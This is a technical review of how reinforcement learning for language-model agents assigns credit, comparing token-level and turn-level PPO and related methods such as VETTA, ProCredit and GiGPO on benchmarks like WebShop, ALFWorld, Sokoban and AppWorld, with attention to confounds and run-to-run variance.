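| Token weights shuffled within each command | 90.3% | 80.7% | 45.6% |
| Equal credit for all commands | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |

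Credit for commands mattered more than credit for tokens on all three benchmarks. The token weights still helped on two, even though FACTOR uses them only in steps 11 to 49 of 150. The continuations require 3.5 times as many environment interactions as the baseline and 25% more time. They also require an environment that can return to a saved state.

### Real contribution or critic noise?

The token term in VETTA contains no information about how the current attempt ended, because the return cancels. It consists entirely of differences between the critic's predictions, so it can be only as good as the critic. The term is also hard to interpret, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. In a successful ALFWorld attempt, the agent had to look at a book under a lamp. In the command to pick up the book, the word "from" received a token term of −0.695. The word was not necessarily a mistake;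 the critic's prediction before it was just higher than the response's average. In the final command, "desklamp" received +0.421 and the "1" after it +0.441. The prediction hardly changed between the two words, so the positive term for "desklamp" does not mean that writing it improved the predicted outcome.

Even with a perfect critic, VETTA's centred term would give early tokens more weight than late ones. Suppose every response has $L$ tokens and the data is fresh. The turn's advantage then gives each token the right update on average, and the centred term adds $\alpha(L-j)/L$ times that update for token $j$. This extra credit comes from the predictions that follow the token in the same response, and late tokens have few of them. With $\alpha = 3$ and 100 tokens, the first token gets almost four times its normal weight and the last gets no extra weight. Since the command usually comes last,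 VETTA favours early reasoning, the opposite of ActFocus. Part of VETTA's gain on WebShop may come from this weighting rather than from identifying important words.

MPO's lower $\lambda$ mostly avoids the imbalance. In a 300-token response with $\alpha = 1$, a perfect critic would roughly double the weight of every token, so the benefit would have to come from less noisy credit. The gain on all three search benchmarks and the decline when $\alpha$ is too large are consistent with a token term that carries useful information and some noise. But neither MPO nor VETTA includes a control that shuffles the token terms within each response, which would show whether it matters which tokens get the credit.

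FACTOR does have this control, and Ma and colleagues also tested directly whether its weights reflect a token's contribution. In 500 ALFWorld commands with positive credit, they replaced either the quarter of tokens with the highest weights or the quarter with the lowest with random words of the same part of speech and similar frequency, then let the agent continue. Replacing the high-weight tokens lowered the return by 13.7 points more than replacing the low-weight ones. The difference was still 10.2 points between tokens that were equally probable under the model, so token probability does not explain most of it.

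The weights therefore partly reflect real contribution, though Ma and colleagues caution that verbs and object names tend to have both high weights and important functions. The environment's reply may also repeat words from the command, which makes those words more likely in hindsight whether or not they mattered. The test also used ALFWorld, the one benchmark where the agent did just as well with equal weights.

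## Experiments that compare token-level and action-level updates

Few experiments switch only one part of the update, such as the advantage, between token level and action level while holding everything else fixed. For example, POAD beat TWOSOME, but it also trained on each batch of data five times, while TWOSOME trained on each batch once. Later comparisons of token-level PPO with Turn-PPO change the advantage, the ratio and the critic together, and their results disagree, with Turn-PPO far ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

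### Turn-PPO's own test

Li and colleagues trained agents on WebShop and on a text version of Sokoban. They used Qwen2.5 models and the newer Qwen3, which they ran with and without reasoning. The table shows the average reward, and "crash" means training failed.

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | **0.75** |
| WebShop | Qwen3, 1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | **0.80** |
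| WebShop | Qwen3, 1.7B, reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | **0.55** |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5, 3B | Crash | 1.93 | **2.29** |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5, 7B | Crash | 2.90 | **3.74** |

Turn-PPO has the highest reward in every row, but its lead on WebShop is only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where a perfect purchase earns 1. The paper gives no error bars, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The gaps on Sokoban are larger, at 0.36 and 0.84. In one common version of the game, solving a puzzle earns about 11 points, minus 0.1 for every step. If these scores use the same scale, the 0.84 gap corresponds to roughly eight more solved puzzles per hundred.

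Both versions of PPO used the same learning rates, batch sizes and clipping limit. They differed in the advantage, the ratio and the critic's training, so the table can't show which of the three helped. In addition, Li and colleagues tuned the discount and $\lambda$ only for Turn-PPO. They chose the values on WebShop with the reasoning version of Qwen3, the setting with the smallest gap in the table. Tuning therefore helped little there, though it may have mattered more on Sokoban.

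On WebShop, each PPO training batch contained 256 attempts, each at a different task. On Sokoban, each batch contained 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 puzzles. The Sokoban batches go against the paper's advice to use one attempt per task so that the critic does not overfit. If a token-level critic overfits more easily than an action-level one, this would explain part of the larger gap on Sokoban.

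#### Clipping and crashes

On Sokoban, Turn-PPO clipped a much higher share of its data than token-level PPO did. Li and colleagues attribute Turn-PPO's stability to this clipping, because PPO skips a whole response when the policy has changed too much on it. But a response-level ratio easily leaves the clipping range, and the software split each batch into four minibatches, so the later updates used stale data. Frequent clipping would be expected under these conditions whether or not the changes were harmful. In LOOP's experiments, turn-level ratios also left the clipping range often, but they performed worse than token-level ratios.

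GRPO crashed in three of the five settings. Li and colleagues investigated this on WebShop with the reasoning model. They stopped dividing by the standard deviation, removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, and put more distinct tasks in each batch. The last change delayed the crash, but none of the three prevented it.

Token-level PPO uses the same kind of ratio as GRPO and finished all five runs, so GRPO's crashes are not evidence against token-level updates. The main difference between the two methods is that PPO has a critic, while GRPO gives the whole trajectory one advantage. In the two settings where GRPO was stable, it scored within 0.01 of token-level PPO.

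### Turn-PPO as a baseline for VETTA

Chen and colleagues compare VETTA with three versions of PPO. The first copies the final reward to every response and runs GAE within each one. Its scores come from the GiGPO paper and were measured with that paper's evaluation procedure. Chen and colleagues trained the other two, Turn-PPO and token-level PPO with GAE across turns, using full-size critics for both.

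On Sokoban, a 3-billion-parameter model that saw the board as an image and was rewarded only for solving the puzzle solved 35.4% of puzzles with token-level PPO and 78.1% with Turn-PPO. On ScienceWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 40.6% with token-level PPO and 50.7% with Turn-PPO. Turn-PPO also did better on ALFWorld at both model sizes tested, reaching 94.3% with the larger one. On WebShop, token-level PPO did slightly better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and had a larger lead with the 7-billion-parameter model, where it reached 74.8%.

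As in Li and colleagues' test, the advantage, the ratio and the critic's training all changed together. Chen and colleagues' token-level code also caps a token's ratio at 3 when its advantage is negative, whereas ordinary PPO sets no upper limit in that case. Their version of Turn-PPO has no such cap. The cap cannot explain why token-level PPO lost on Sokoban, but it may have helped token-level PPO on WebShop.

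The WebShop result conflicts with the small lead that Li and colleagues found for Turn-PPO. The two groups used different models and rewards. Li and colleagues gave partial credit for a partial match, such as 0.8 for the hoodie, while Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a perfect purchase and nothing for a partial match.

Chen and colleagues' experiments also conflict with each other. In their WebShop ablation, both methods used two-block critics and token-level ratios, and turn-level credit scored 23 points higher than token-level credit when each critic learned only the values for its own level. When the critics were full-size and Turn-PPO used a response-level ratio, token-level PPO scored slightly higher. Either critic size and ratio type can reverse the result, or single training runs vary enough to do so.

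#### How much chance could explain

The error bars on Chen and colleagues' scores come from three evaluations of a single trained agent per method, so they do not measure variation between training runs. Scores could differ far more between agents trained separately with the same method.

In the HyGAE experiments, which also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban from images, repeated runs of token-level PPO had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. If both of Chen and colleagues' agents vary that much between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 30 points. Assuming a normal distribution, a gap of 43 points or more would then appear about 15% of the time even if the methods were equally good.

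In the HyGAE paper's Sokoban results, token-level credit scored higher than Turn-PPO, though the Turn-PPO score probably comes from an earlier paper. It is unclear from the two papers which level is better for this game.

The 10.1-point gap on ScienceWorld is less likely to be sampling error in the evaluation. The test set has 1,819 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points. Variation between training runs could still contribute to the gap.

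### GEM: turn-level PPO without a token-level rival

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of environments for training language agents and compares algorithms in eight of them. Li and colleagues cite it as a sign that turn-level PPO typically does better in multi-turn tasks. However, GEM's results compare turn-level credit with GRPO's single advantage for the whole trajectory. All the PPO agents in GEM are turn-level, so the results do not replicate Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO.

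GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-response tasks. It fell behind in Sudoku and in a number-guessing game, where the agent earns rewards along the way and GRPO cannot credit them to particular turns. Turn-level PPO had the highest return on Sudoku but did poorly on Minesweeper. Liu and colleagues attribute both results to the critic, which can be very useful but is difficult to train reliably.

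Their own method has no critic. It computes the discounted return from each turn, subtracts the average over all turns in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. This rule matched or beat PPO and GRPO in all eight environments, so an agent can benefit from turn-level credit without learning to predict values.

The comparison with GRPO is complicated by the discount factor, which was 0.9 per turn for PPO and the critic-free method in the games, while GRPO had no discount. In the guessing game, the agent has to find a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained with the critic-free method learned binary search, which halves the range each time. With 0.999, the agent in the paper's example repeated an earlier guess and ran out of attempts. GRPO may have done worse in such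 games partly because, without a discount, its training did not reward finishing early.

### ProCredit: spreading one reward over tokens

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test. It compares turn-level with token-level credit while keeping the token ratios and the average over all tokens the same. It uses no critic, so differences in critic training cannot affect the result.

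The agents work on everyday tasks in AppWorld, which determines success by running checks on the final state of the apps. During training, ProCredit runs these checks after every turn and rewards the turn in proportion to the change in the share of checks that pass. In the paper's example, the agent must move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. Each of these three changes satisfies one check and earns a reward of 0.5/3, or 0.167. Undoing a correct change loses the same amount, and reading the list of alarms earns nothing.

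In the turn-level version, all the tokens in a response share credit based on $G$, the outcome reward plus all the progress rewards from this turn onwards. In the token-level version, token $k$ of a response with $n$ tokens gets credit based on

$$G - r\,\frac{k}{n},$$

where $r$ is the turn's own progress reward. If a response of 100 tokens moves the alarm correctly, the first token loses 0.002 of the 0.167 and the last token loses all of it.

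The table shows the share of tasks completed on AppWorld's standard test set, given as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Level of credit | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, outcome only (GRPO) | 66.3 ± 1.3% | 72.8 ± 1.0% | 75.0 ± 0.6% |
| Trajectory, outcome plus final progress | 65.4 ± 4.1% | 74.8 ± 2.5% | 76.4 ± 1.4% |
| Turn | **71.5 ± 0.5%** | **78.2 ± 2.6%** | **78.7 ± 0.9%** |
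| Token | 63.2 ± 3.7% | 74.6 ± 4.8% | 78.5 ± 3.6% |
| Turn, with a discount of 0.95 | 68.5 ± 2.5% | 68.2 ± 5.7% | 65.1 ± 7.4% |

With the smallest model, the turn-level version is 8.3 points ahead of the token-level version, well beyond the variation between runs. The lead shrinks to 3.6 points with the mid-sized model, which is about the same as the variation between runs, and disappears with the largest. Ma and colleagues conclude that moving to token-level credit does not improve performance.

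Ma and colleagues' result applies to this particular way of dividing credit, which doesn't use information about which tokens mattered. Credit falls steadily from the first token to the last, and the command usually comes at the end, so the tokens that moved the alarm get the least credit. On average, each token in the response gets only about half of the progress reward. A token-level critic could give the command more credit than the reasoning before it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level version only dilutes the same reward.

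Comparing turn-level with trajectory-level credit is more informative. Adding the final progress to each attempt's score gives the algorithm the same total reward as ProCredit, but no information about when the progress occurred. This did not reliably improve on GRPO, while ProCredit, which credits progress to the turn that made it, did better at all three sizes.

### GiGPO as a reference without a critic

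GiGPO assigns turn-level credit without a critic. Like GACA, it compares the outcomes of different attempts that reached the same observation. For example, a click that led to a better purchase than other clicks from the same page gets a positive turn advantage. GiGPO adds this to GRPO's trajectory advantage, assigns the sum to every token in the response, and keeps a separate ratio for each token.

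*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* collects published success rates for GRPO and GiGPO:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, original set-up | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO, newer set-up | 93.3% | 95.6% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

In the original set-up, adding turn-level credit raised success by 9 to 14 points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 3.5 points lower than Chen and colleagues' Turn-PPO on ALFWorld and 0.4 points higher than their token-level PPO on WebShop. Using a critic therefore gave no consistent advantage on these two benchmarks.

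The last row shows the same algorithm run with newer software, a different history window and, on WebShop, a limit of 30 steps instead of 15. These changes added 2.6 to 6.6 points, more than many of the gaps between competing methods. Longer training can also raise scores. An agent trained with GACA scored 92.2% on ALFWorld after 150 updates and 96.9% after 275. When a paper compares its method with scores copied from another paper, differences of a few points may come from the set-up.

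GACA also tested the two kinds of credit separately on ALFWorld, with everything else the same. The agent reached 85.9% with trajectory credit alone and 84.6% with turn credit alone. It did much better with an equal mixture than with either alone.

GiGPO did not consistently beat GRPO in Ma and colleagues' AppWorld experiments. They grouped turns by which checks had passed. This is a much coarser match than an identical page, because two attempts can pass the same checks and still need different next steps.

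### What each experiment changed

The table lists which parts of the update differed in each comparison. LOOP is included because it varied only the ratio.

| Comparison | Advantage | Ratio and clipping | Critic's training | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-PPO's own test | Changed | Changed | Changed | Discount and $\lambda$ tuned only for Turn-PPO |
| VETTA's baselines | Changed | Changed | Changed | Extra cap for token-level PPO |
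| VETTA's ablation, each critic learning only the matching values | Changed | Same | Changed | Discount per turn, none per token |
| VETTA's ablation, both critics learning both values | Changed | Same | Same | Discount per turn, none per token |
| ProCredit | Changed | Same | No critic | Token version dilutes the reward |
| LOOP | Same | Changed | No critic | None |

The second version of VETTA's ablation is the only one that switches from turn-level to learned token-level advantages without changing how the critic is trained. In that version, token-level credit scored 7.6 points higher on WebShop, but each method was trained only once and the two used different discount factors. In MPO's search experiments, removing the token-level term lowered the scores.

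### Which explanations fit the results?

#### Response length and number of turns

Long responses hurt token-level PPO when it discounts within them, as NTPO does. This effect cannot explain Li and colleagues' results, because their token-level PPO had no discount. Qwen3 with reasoning produced the longest responses in their tests, and Turn-PPO led by only 0.01 with that model. This is a weak test, however, because the model's reasoning stayed excessively long and its reward did not improve during training.

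In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the number of turns allowed didn't predict which method won. Turn-PPO won on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where the limit was 50 turns, but its largest lead and its only defeat came on Sokoban and WebShop, where the limit was 15. The number of turns may still matter. Turn-level credit might be expected to help most in long tasks, because PPO has more turns to divide the credit between.

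#### Sparse rewards

All four tasks gave the agent a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, apart from small penalties for invalid or badly formatted actions. Sparse rewards alone therefore cannot explain why token-level PPO did better on WebShop and worse on the other three.

More frequent rewards generally help. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design* (2025) added rewards for individual turns to both GRPO and PPO, and its search agents learned faster and answered more accurately than agents given one reward per trajectory. Ma and colleagues found a further benefit when every attempt in a group fails at a task. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but in 55% of these groups with their smallest model, some attempts had made more progress than others. Both findings concern which rewards the agent receives, and both token-level and action-level updates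 can use those rewards.

#### Off-policy data

The choice of ratio is important when data is stale, but experiments on it have had mixed results. SO-PPO remained stable where token-level PPO collapsed, while LOOP performed best with token-level ratios.

Differences in staleness do not explain Chen and colleagues' results either. They trained VETTA on Sokoban and WebShop with the same number of attempts per batch, minibatch size and turn limit. If the baselines shared these settings, their data was probably about equally stale on both tasks, yet a different method won on each. A useful experiment would make one update from each fresh batch. The ratio would then be 1 for both tokens and responses, and any remaining difference would have to come from the advantage, the critic or the averaging.

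#### The discount factor

Several comparisons discount turn-level credit but not token-level credit. In ProCredit, changing the turn-level discount from 0.95 to 1 raised task completion by 3.1, 10.0 and 13.5 points for the three model sizes. In two of the three cases, this gain was larger than the difference between turn-level and token-level credit.

A discount reduces the credit for early turns when the agent takes longer to succeed. With a discount of 0.95, the two smaller agents' trajectories became 9% and 20% shorter than GRPO's, and most of the lost successes were on medium and hard tasks that needed more steps. But in the number-guessing game, shorter attempts were better. A discount can help or hurt turn-level PPO depending on the task, so a fair comparison would tune it for both turn-level and token-level PPO, and token-level PPO would apply it only between turns.

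#### The quality of the critic

Differences between critics are the explanation that best fits the conflicting results. In Chen and colleagues' WebShop ablation, turn-level credit performed better when each critic learned values only at its own level, but token-level credit performed better when both critics learned values at both levels. GEM's failure on Minesweeper suggests that a critic that makes one prediction per turn can also be inaccurate.

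The search experiments with MPO support the same conclusion. On BrowseComp-Plus, token-level PPO and the version of MPO with only response-level credit scored within a point of each other. SAO, which also uses token-level credit but trains its critic more carefully, scored two to three points higher than both. SAO also changes the clipping, so its critic may not account for the whole difference, and each method was trained only once.

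If the critic is the main cause, a result from one model or environment may not carry over to another. In direct comparisons of token-level PPO and Turn-PPO, the largest model had 7 billion parameters. Turn-PPO's lead on Sokoban grew with model size, while the turn-level lead in ProCredit shrank to almost nothing at 35 billion parameters. Neither trend is reliable enough to extend to larger models.

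The tasks are also narrow: shopping, household chores, simple science, box-pushing and everyday apps. None involves repairing a large code repository or operating a computer through its screen, where a single response may contain many separate decisions. Hou and colleagues, who developed SAO for long agentic tasks including software repair, found that one prediction per step worked worse than one per token, so Turn-PPO's leads on Sokoban and ScienceWorld may not extend to coding agents.
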